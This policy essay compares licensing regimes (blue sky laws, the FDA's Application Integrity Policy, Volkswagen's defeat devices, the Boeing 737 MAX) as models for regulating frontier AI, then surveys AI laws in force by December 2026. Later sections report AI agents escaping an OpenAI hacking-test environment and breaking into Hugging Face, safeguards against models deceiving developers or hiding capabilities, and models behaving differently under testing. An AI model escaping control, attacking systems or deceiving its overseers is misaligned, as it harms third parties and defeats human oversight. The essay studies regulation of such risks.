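States passed blue sky laws at different times, which allows a better comparison than a single nationwide change would. Researchers can compare how companies changed in states that had just passed a law with how they changed over the same years in states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of shocks that affect all states equally. Its results are misleading if trends in the states that passed laws already differed from those in the other states.

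Agrawal studied 152 mining companies incorporated in 25 states between 1899 and 1918. Mining was notorious for fraud, and he expected investors to become more willing to buy shares once the law protected them. After a state passed a blue sky law, its companies increased their dividends by an amount equal to 6 to 13 per cent of their sales. They had 10 to 14 per cent more shares outstanding and owned at least 29 per cent more property and equipment. Their market value relative to cash flow also rose by 14 to 39 per cent, depending on the calculation.

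Federal courts struck down the laws that Michigan and West Virginia passed in 1913, and both states passed revised versions in 1915. Dividends and share issues rose only after the 1915 laws, so a general mining boom around 1913 is an unlikely explanation for the study's results. Market valuations, however, rose earlier, perhaps because investors expected the states to pass new laws.

Maine's law of 1913 matters more for the choice between honesty and risk, because it banned fraud but did not require companies to get permission before selling shares. Agrawal found that companies incorporated in Maine responded much as the other companies did, and he concluded that investors valued protection from fraud more than official screening. If he is right, the benefits of these laws came from banning fraud, and merit review added little.

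That conclusion depends on 24 Maine companies and on an assumption about where they sold their shares. Blue sky laws applied where shares were sold, but Agrawal knew only where each company was incorporated. More than a third of his sample was incorporated in Maine, New Jersey or Delaware, which are unlikely to have had so many mines. If a Maine company sold its shares mainly in Boston, Maine's law protected few of its buyers. Agrawal replies that investors at the time mostly bought local shares, and that mistakes of this kind would make his estimates too small.

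Mahoney and Mei object that established companies could benefit from a law that kept newcomers out of the market. They used census figures, recorded every five years from 1899 to 1919, for all the capital used in manufacturing in each of the 48 states, rather than following individual companies. They estimate that capital was about 24 per cent lower than it would have been without the laws. Business failures also rose by 2.6 a year for every 1,000 firms, from a typical rate of about nine. They suspect that officials refused too many sound companies because the public would blame them for approving a fraud but not for preventing a factory from being built.

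Mahoney and Mei's main estimate is uncertain because capital in the early-adopting states was already growing more slowly before any state had a blue sky law. After adjusting for differences such as railways and coal, they estimate a shortfall of about 18 per cent between 1899 and 1904 and another 14 per cent between 1904 and 1909. The shortfall between 1909 and 1914, when the laws were adopted, was about 16 per cent. The earlier figures are imprecise and not statistically significant, but the same slow growth might have continued without the laws.

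The evidence from Kansas is somewhat better. Mahoney and Mei built a "synthetic Kansas", a weighted average of Mississippi, Indiana, Nevada and Minnesota whose manufacturing capital per person had closely followed that of Kansas since 1880. By 1914 Kansas had 16 per cent less manufacturing capital per person than the synthetic version. When the researchers ran the same test on 21 states that had no law at the time, none showed such an unusual gap. Even so, the result depends on one census taken three years after the law, and on the assumption that an average that is half Mississippi is a good guide to what would have happened in Kansas without the law.

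The two studies also disagree about new companies. Agrawal found that states with blue sky laws had at least as many new incorporations as before, and that small new companies had more authorised capital, the amount of stock that a company's charter allows it to issue. Mahoney and Mei reply that this figure is a legal formality and need not match what investors paid in. They are right about the measure, but their census figures don't show whether slow growth came from refused applications or from something else.

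Both studies could be partly correct. A ban on fraud may have helped companies that could already reach investors, while requiring permission may have kept smaller companies from raising money. In that case, the best law would have punished lies and let investors judge the merits, much as the federal system does.

### China's change to registration

China has tried to move in the opposite direction from Kansas. Its securities regulator used to decide which companies could sell shares to the public. It introduced a registration system on Shanghai's new STAR Market for technology companies in 2019 and extended it to the rest of the market in early 2023. According to Mahoney and Mei, the regulator wanted the 2023 reform to give investors more choice and make the outcome of an application easier to predict.

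The regulator was soon judging merits again. In March 2024 it announced that it would allow new offerings only when the market could absorb them, forbid companies to raise "excessive" amounts and control prices more strictly. Such a system judges more than the honesty of applications, even if the law calls it registration. In the first quarter of that year the volume of offerings fell by 65 per cent compared with 2023, and 73 companies withdrew their applications. A weak stock market may have caused part of the fall.

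This makes the Chinese reform hard to use as a test. Comparing STAR companies with companies on the older boards mixes the effect of registration with the effects of a different industry, different trading rules and the admission of companies that had not yet made a profit. Comparing offerings before and after 2023 avoids some of these problems, but only for the year or so before officials tightened control. A rise in fraud or a fall in prices over that period might show the effect of approving more companies, but it could not show the effect of ignoring risk, because the regulator still considered risk.

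### Removing discretion over firearm permits

Securities cases mostly concern losses to the people who bought the shares, but firearm permits offer some evidence about risks to other people. Since the 1980s many US states have replaced discretionary permits with the shall-issue laws that the Supreme Court approved of in *Bruen*, or have stopped requiring a permit to carry a gun.

Early studies reached conflicting results. Lott and Mustard (1997) found that violent crime fell after states made permits easier to get, but a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded in 2004 that the evidence was too weak to show an effect in either direction. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) used the method that Mahoney and Mei applied to Kansas, comparing each state that made this change with a synthetic version of itself. They estimated that after ten years, violent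 crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. RAND, an American research institute that reviews gun studies, has since given its highest rating to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase firearm homicides.

These results are a reason for caution about removing official discretion where strangers bear the risk. They are much weaker evidence about an integrity-only rule, which would also give permits to honest applicants with disqualifying convictions. The studies also measure the total effect of a change in the law, including any increase in gun thefts and any change in how police and criminals behave, so they cannot show the average danger posed by applicants whom officials would previously have refused.

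### Risks that buyers can price and risks to other people

A buyer who knows about a risk can demand a lower price. Suppose a share will pay $100 if a mine contains gold and nothing if it doesn't. If the company honestly reports a 50 per cent chance of gold, investors will pay up to about $50. If it reports a 10 per cent chance, they will pay about $10. The company's owners receive less for a worse mine, so they have a reason to look for a better one before they sell. Nobody has to buy the share, and those who do can lose no more than they paid. Disclosure can therefore control the risk even though the SEC never refuses an honest company.

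The people whom Ashdown's model might harm are in a different position. Suppose releasing the model would earn the company $100 million and create a one in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, ten times the profit. But Ashdown's customers have no reason to pay less after reading about the danger, because each faces almost the same risk of infection whether or not they buy the model. People who never use it face the risk too, and never agreed to it at any price. Honest disclosure therefore leaves the release profitable unless a court or regulator charges Ashdown for the harm, or customers' consciences make them less willing to buy.

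Some AI risks are closer to those of shares. A law firm that buys a model known to invent one citation in 50 can pay less for it, check its work or choose another supplier. But the firm's clients may bear part of the loss without knowing it used the model. A rule that judges only the honesty of the application is easiest to defend when the buyer understands the risk, suffers most of the harm and can decline to buy.

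According to Hilke, minimum standards could work better than disclosure if regulators can judge quality when buyers can't, and if buyers want much the same thing. Investors don't meet the second condition, because some like risky shares and others do not. The condition is much closer to being met for epidemics, since almost everyone wants to avoid one. It is still unclear whether officials can recognise a dangerous AI model, and the record of merit review in the 1970s is not encouraging.

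The formal model shows why that record matters even when the possible harm is huge. If reviewers refused 56 per cent of applicants, as Dolley did on the lower count, but chose them at random, about 4.4 of the ten dangerous models would still get a licence, and 50 of the 90 safe ones would not. Such a review would be better than the integrity-only rule only if one dangerous licence did more harm than about 12 wrongful refusals. But at that level of harm, refusing all 100 applications would be better still. Reviewing applications one by one is worthwhile only if the reviewers can tell dangerous models from safe ones more reliably than the states could tell good shares from bad.

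## Case histories of false applications and of honest but dangerous products

Reviewers can't tell dangerous products from safe ones if the evidence they receive is false. Even with good evidence, they can't block a dangerous product if the law gives them no power to refuse it. The lack of that power led to more than 100 deaths from a medicine sold in the United States in 1937. Authorities received false evidence about generic drugs, Volkswagen's diesel cars and the Boeing 737 MAX. In each case, it helps to ask what would have happened if the company had told the authority everything.

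### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs, which treat bacterial infections. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid version meant to appeal to children. The company's chemist, Watkins, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and Massengill sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity. It killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

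Massengill did not have to submit an application, so it could not have lied in one. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a new drug without official approval, and the FDA mainly policed what companies claimed about their ingredients. The agency could act against the poison only because it was called an "elixir". Elixirs normally contain alcohol and this one had none, so the label was misleading. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* concludes that the FDA would otherwise have had no power to confiscate the product. If Massengill had sold the same liquid as a "solution", the label would have been accurate and the FDA would have had to leave it on the market.

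An integrity-only licence would not have stopped the sale either, because Massengill could have truthfully said that it had no toxicity tests. But if the application had required an animal test, the company would probably have learned that the solvent was deadly and dropped the product, since it had nothing to gain from poisoning its customers. The case is therefore stronger evidence for compulsory testing than for a power to refuse a licence. That power matters when a company sees a bad result and wants to go ahead anyway, or disputes what the result means. Massengill might have been such a company, because it would not admit any wrongdoing even after the deaths.

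A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years. By 1937 legislators had settled most of their disagreements about it, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, and the deaths hastened its passage. According to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, public anger over the deaths also reshaped the bill's sections on drugs before President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938.

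The new law required companies to prove that a drug was safe before releasing it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this changed the FDA from a policing agency that seized adulterated drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new drugs. At first, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as a registration of shares takes effect after 20 days unless the SEC intervenes. Unlike the SEC, the FDA could object to an honest application because the drug was dangerous.

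### Fraud in generic drug applications

Fifty years later the FDA had ample power to refuse unsafe drugs, but some of the data it relied on were false. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of an existing drug files an abbreviated application. The company doesn't have to repeat the original safety trials, but it must show that its copy is equivalent to the original and that it can manufacture the copy properly. If the data it submits are false, the FDA has little other evidence by which to judge the copy.

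In July 1988 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives began investigating generic drug companies and FDA staff. By mid-1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from companies and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. Every company that had paid FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent data, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991). When the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, it usually found more in the others. It concluded that checking only the applications in which it had already found false data would be inadequate.

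The result was the 1991 policy on fraud, now usually known as the Application Integrity Policy.

### How the Application Integrity Policy works

The procedure begins when an FDA employee suspects a "wrongful act" and reports it. The term covers fraud, bribery and untrue statements of material fact, including omissions. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of instructions for its staff, also includes a pattern of errors caused by incompetence or negligence. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, because careless work can make data as unreliable as lies do.

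FDA investigators then inspect the company to find out how far the problem extends. To invoke the policy, the agency generally needs evidence of a pattern or practice that raises a significant question about the reliability of the data. If it invokes the policy because of an untrue statement, it should record in writing that the statement was material. The policy can cover a few applications, everything from one factory or everything the company has submitted. When the doubt affects only one application, the agency normally refuses that application or withdraws its approval.

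Once the FDA invokes the policy, it writes to the company, lists the affected applications and suspends scientific review of them. It asks the company to state within ten days what it intends to do about each one. The agency can make exceptions for a drug that patients badly need, for example if no other supplier can make enough of it.

To have the policy lifted, the company must bring in a qualified outside consultant who is free to look for every wrongful act. It must also remove the people involved from authority over matters the FDA regulates, withdraw questionable applications and carry out a plan to prevent further problems. FDA inspectors check this work themselves. If they are satisfied, the agency lifts the policy from all the company's affected applications together, and scientific review starts again, though a drug can still fail it.

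The policy works alongside the FDA's powers to refuse an application:

| Measure | Usual reason | Effect | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application Integrity Policy | A pattern of unreliable data | Scientific review stops | Audit its data, correct the causes and withdraw bad applications |
| Refusal for an untrue statement | The application misstates a material fact | The FDA may refuse the application | After fraud, submit a new application that identifies the false parts |
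| Refusal for lack of proven safety | Tests show danger or fail to show safety | The FDA refuses the application | Produce better evidence or change the drug |

Only the last measure would stop Ashdown, whose data are accurate. Birchall's single missing test would probably not trigger the Application Integrity Policy, though it could justify refusing that application if the test was material.

Companies objected that suspending review amounted to a ban without a hearing, at a time when the FDA had no legal power to ban dishonest applicants. The agency replied that it was only changing the order and timing of its work, and that the usual procedures would still apply to any refusal. This describes the law fairly but understates the harm to a company, because a drug may lose most of its commercial value during a long suspension. The dates in the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* show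 that Diagnostic Products Corporation got off the list after 18 months, while Hill Dermaceuticals was on it for ten years.

Another critic pointed out that a company has little reason to report its own fraud if the FDA is unlikely to find out. The FDA agreed that this mattered but left the issue to its policy on penalties, and it refused to promise that companies that cooperated could keep approvals based on fraudulent data.

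### Ranbaxy

In August 2005 the FDA received information suggesting fraud at two Indian factories owned by Ranbaxy, a large generic drug manufacturer. Inspectors visited both the following February. At the Paonta Sahib factory, they found hundreds of drug samples in refrigerators.

The samples were there for stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength and purity until its expiry date. A company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals. Cold usually slows a drug's decay, so refrigerating the samples can make the drug look more stable than it is. Ranbaxy had told the FDA that it stored the samples at room temperature or in the warmer conditions used for accelerated tests, and had not mentioned the refrigerators.

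The letter from the FDA (2009) to Ranbaxy's chief executive describes many other falsehoods. Ranbaxy had reported tests at three, six and nine months that it had actually carried out on the same day or within a few days of each other. An audit of its pending applications found 2,257 errors in test dates. Manufacturing records contained the signatures of employees who were not in the factory on the dates shown. In July 2007 Ranbaxy disclosed that it had refrigerated samples of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but a set of corrected reports it submitted that November left this out.

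At least one of the errors concealed a possible defect. Ranbaxy's original data showed a drug passing an impurity test, but the corrected data showed one batch over the limit. But when the FDA (2009) announced on 25 February that it was applying the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib, it said it had no evidence that drugs on the market failed their quality specifications, and it advised patients to keep taking the drugs.

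By then the FDA had already blocked imports of 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs because of poor manufacturing practices. It acted on the integrity of the data five months after that block, and three and a half years after the original tip. An honesty check can be slow even when the regulator can inspect a factory and compare its records.

The case reached the courts in January 2012 with a settlement that required Ranbaxy to hire outside auditors, withdraw any application found to contain false data and set up an office of data reliability, as described in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. In May 2013 the company pleaded guilty to seven felonies, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). It admitted selling adulterated drugs and making material false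 statements to the FDA. It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

The FDA had also erred by giving tentative approval to Ranbaxy's copies of the drugs Nexium and Valcyte. It rescinded both approvals in 2014 because of the company's manufacturing problems, and Ranbaxy sued. According to Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Exclusivity Implosion Pushes Valcyte Generics Towards Launch; Nexium Remains ‘Very Hazy’* (2014), the judge found that FDA staff had been "granting approval without knowing why" but allowed the agency to correct its error. The correction took years, which was unusual, but Robins Kaplan's *Ranbaxy Labs., Ltd. v. Burwell* explains that the court blamed the delay partly on Ranbaxy's fraudulent reporting and would not let the company benefit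 from the fraud.

Sun Pharma completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in March 2015. The FDA's list, as revised in December 2021, still included the Paonta Sahib factory, nearly thirteen years after the agency added it. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* also includes a May 2023 letter about failures to comply with the 2012 settlement at another former Ranbaxy factory, in Mohali.

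An authority that judged only honesty could have refused Ranbaxy's applications as soon as it proved the falsehoods. But if Ranbaxy had truthfully reported the batch that exceeded the impurity limit, the same authority would have had to approve the drug.

### Volkswagen's diesel certificates

Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a new model in the United States. The EPA grants it if the model meets fixed pollution limits, which makes this a form of merits review. Carmakers do much of the testing themselves, on rollers in a laboratory, and must list in their application any device that changes how the emissions controls work.

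Around 2006 Volkswagen's engineers realised that their new diesel engine could not meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and still attract enough customers. They wrote software that detected laboratory tests and turned the emissions controls fully on, so the car passed. On the road the software reduced the controls, and the car could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen did not disclose the software in its applications and told regulators that the cars complied.

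The deception continued after the cars were on sale. When parts of some exhaust systems failed, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They refined the software to use the steering wheel's angle, which hardly changes when a car is on rollers. In its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that employees had hidden the true purpose of this update from American regulators and customers.

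The EPA would have seen the false result even if it had tested every car in its own laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with equipment carried on board, and reported in 2014 that two Volkswagens greatly exceeded the limit. Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.

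If Volkswagen had described its software honestly, the EPA would have refused the certificates, because the law forbids devices that defeat emissions controls. An integrity-only rule would have set no pollution limit, so Volkswagen could have disclosed the software and sold the same cars, and would have had less reason to lie. In the formal model, too, dangerous applicants have more reason to lie under merits review. The answer is to make cheating harder, as the EPA did soon afterwards when it told carmakers it would add tests under normal driving conditions. Frontier AI poses a related difficulty, because a model may behave differently when tested even if nobody programmed it to.

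Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to the much larger cost of buying back cars and compensating their owners. American judges sent two of its employees to prison. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

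### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's case is harder to classify because some officials knew facts that others did not. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

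The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had to approve both the aircraft and the training pilots would need. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing, because US law lets the agency delegate certification work to the company's own employees.

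Boeing originally intended MCAS to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, including those just after take-off. Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of the change that November but did not tell the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. Believing that MCAS operated only in rare conditions, the group left it out of its final report in 2017, and airlines' manuals and training didn't explain it. Boeing later admitted that the two pilots had deceived the group.

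The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for training had not. Some of a regulator's staff can therefore know a fact that its decision-makers don't. Congressional investigators also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test and had described the results as catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and it didn't tell the FAA about the test.

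In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA now knew about MCAS, and in December its staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

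Full disclosure in 2016 might have prevented the first crash, but only if the FAA had used the information to demand a safer design or better training. Under a rule that judged only honesty, Boeing could have described MCAS accurately and sold the aircraft unchanged. Before the second crash, the FAA had both the information and the power to ground the aircraft, but it misjudged the danger, an error that no honesty check could have corrected.

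Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Congress added this duty of candour and kept the FAA's judgment of safety.

The criminal case has ended without a conviction. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots in March 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the settlement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors then made a new agreement not to prosecute Boeing,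 and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at their request. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal.

### Checking honesty before judging risk

The FDA, the EPA and the FAA had the power to refuse a dangerous product. Ranbaxy, Volkswagen and Boeing weakened that power by giving the agencies false or incomplete information. Better honesty checks would have helped because the agencies could then have acted on the truth. Massengill's case was the reverse, since the FDA could act against a misleading word but had no power to act against the product for being poisonous.

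It therefore makes sense for the authority to establish whether it can rely on the application before it judges the risk. The FDA gives a practical reason for this order. Data are the main basis for deciding whether a drug is safe, and scientists who review false data waste their time and may approve a dangerous drug.

The Application Integrity Policy also suggests a less final response to dishonesty than refusal. An AI authority that caught Birchall could suspend its application, have outsiders audit its tests and then judge the model on the corrected evidence. If every applicant caught lying in the formal model went through such an audit and then faced merits review as if it had been honest, the authority would grant 3.6 dangerous licences on average, compared with 4.2 under merits review alone and 3.15 if it refused every detected liar. Of the 2.25 safe but dishonest applicants caught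 in the earlier example, it would wrongly refuse about 0.2 instead of refusing them all.

An audit with no penalty would encourage lying unless the authority caught every lie. An applicant with a dangerous model would do better by lying if the authority missed the lie, and no worse than an honest applicant if the authority caught it. The FDA's system avoids this because a company caught lying loses time, pays for the audit and may have to start again with a new application. Prosecutors can add fines, as they did for Ranbaxy.

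Repeated audits, like repeated requests for further studies, could also become an indirect way of refusing a licence because of risk. The FDA's policy sets no timetable for inspections because the agency thought one impractical, so a company can wait years without a decision it can easily challenge.

### What disasters leave out

People investigated these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often companies lie or how often reviewers make mistakes. They leave out lies that nobody discovered, dangerous products that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal, and safe products that reached patients or customers late because an agency was cautious. Four cases are enough to show that a kind of failure is possible, but not to estimate the detection rates in the formal model.

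The official accounts have weaknesses too. Volkswagen and Boeing agreed to statements of fact as part of deals with prosecutors, and a company may accept a version that blames a few employees. The acquittal of Boeing's technical pilot is a reason for caution about how much responsibility to assign him. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Someone reading about the 2012 simulator test now knows about the crashes, but Boeing's engineers saw its result among many others.

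Successful refusals rarely attract the same attention. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Her decision became famous because other countries had allowed the drug and thousands of children there were born with severe deformities. If those countries had also refused it, few people would know the drug's name.

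## Rules on frontier AI now in force

The FDA, the EPA and the FAA can keep a dangerous product off the market even if its manufacturer has been fully honest about it. The three US states with general laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure instead. The European Commission can restrict a model after its release, and Chinese officials test models before the public can use them. The US government has no licensing statute for AI, but in June 2026 it restricted two models under export law. None of these systems makes false statements the only ground for stopping a model.

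The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law or practice | Power to stop a model because of its risk | Response to false information |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | None in the act, though a court may act under other laws | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | None stated | $1,000 a day for false information left uncorrected in a filing; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
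| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | None reported | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission may tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, filing of generative AI services (in force) | Officials can withhold a filing, mainly because of what the model writes | Cancellation of the filing, and a fine in serious cases |
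| US federal government (current practice) | Export controls | Ordinary criminal law on lying to officials |

### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. A "large" developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control.

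When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary can appear on the day of release, so no official has to read it first. The act doesn't set a limit on risk either. Ashdown could comply by reporting its pathogen result, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

The act bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban could cover a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to the documents that the act requires. This makes it wider than a rule about false statements in a licence application.

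A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both are required, so the test is similar to the FCC's rule that written statements need a reasonable basis. If Ashdown's managers announced that their safeguards were adequate, sincere belief alone would not protect them. Birchall's managers could not claim good faith, because they knew their list was incomplete. They could still argue that leaving out a faulty score was not "materially" misleading, and the act does not define that word.

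Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the penalty could apply to. The ban on misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the act sets no penalty for them.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the final vote, amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Without audits, the state depends heavily on insiders to tell it when a developer has lied. The bill protects employees responsible for handling serious safety risks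 if they report a violation to the attorney general. The amendments removed this protection for contractors, although an outside tester may be the only person besides the developer who has seen a bad result.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The act had been in force for little more than a month when the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for some models in that category, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

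OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

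The good-faith exception might not settle such a case, because it covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, with no exception for a reasonable misreading. To decide whether OpenAI complied, a court might have to determine how autonomous the model was. Judges can therefore face technical disputes about risk even under a law that holds companies to their own commitments.

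But a company writes its own framework, so if OpenAI finds a safeguard too demanding, it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, similarly told Nolan that the law requires little more than a safety plan of the company's choice and honesty about it. The accusation remains unproven, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

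### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A more serious case arose from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

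Officials in other states were the first to ask OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out complex attacks. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 attorneys general asked the company on 3 August to halt the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licensing law might, but it is only a request.

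California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued the company on 16 November. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about such attacks (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

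The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers or seriously interferes with a community, and a court can order the person responsible to end it. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

The complaint concerns both OpenAI's honesty and the danger of its work. It alleges that the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI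 change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

If California wins, a court could restrict how OpenAI tests its models because the tests are dangerous. SB 53 doesn't give any official that power, but it allows such a ruling because it preserves duties and remedies under other laws. The state still has to prove its case, and it sued four months after the attack. A licensing authority could have asked about the test environment beforehand and refused permission if the answers were unsatisfactory.

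SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test qualifies.

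### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, its ban on misleading statements and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It allows higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

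New York also requires registration. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Because the ban covers development as well as release, at first sight it resembles a training licence and a deployment licence combined.

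However, the statement requires much less information than a licence application would. It must include the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office can require more information, but the act does not expressly let it reject a statement or order a company to stop using a model. The system counts as registration under the test of whether an activity is lawful before the authority has decided, because a company that has filed doesn't have to wait for a decision.

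After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that doesn't file, or that files false information and fails to correct it. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The good-faith exception doesn't apply to the filing, but a company that made an honest mistake can stop the daily penalty by correcting it.

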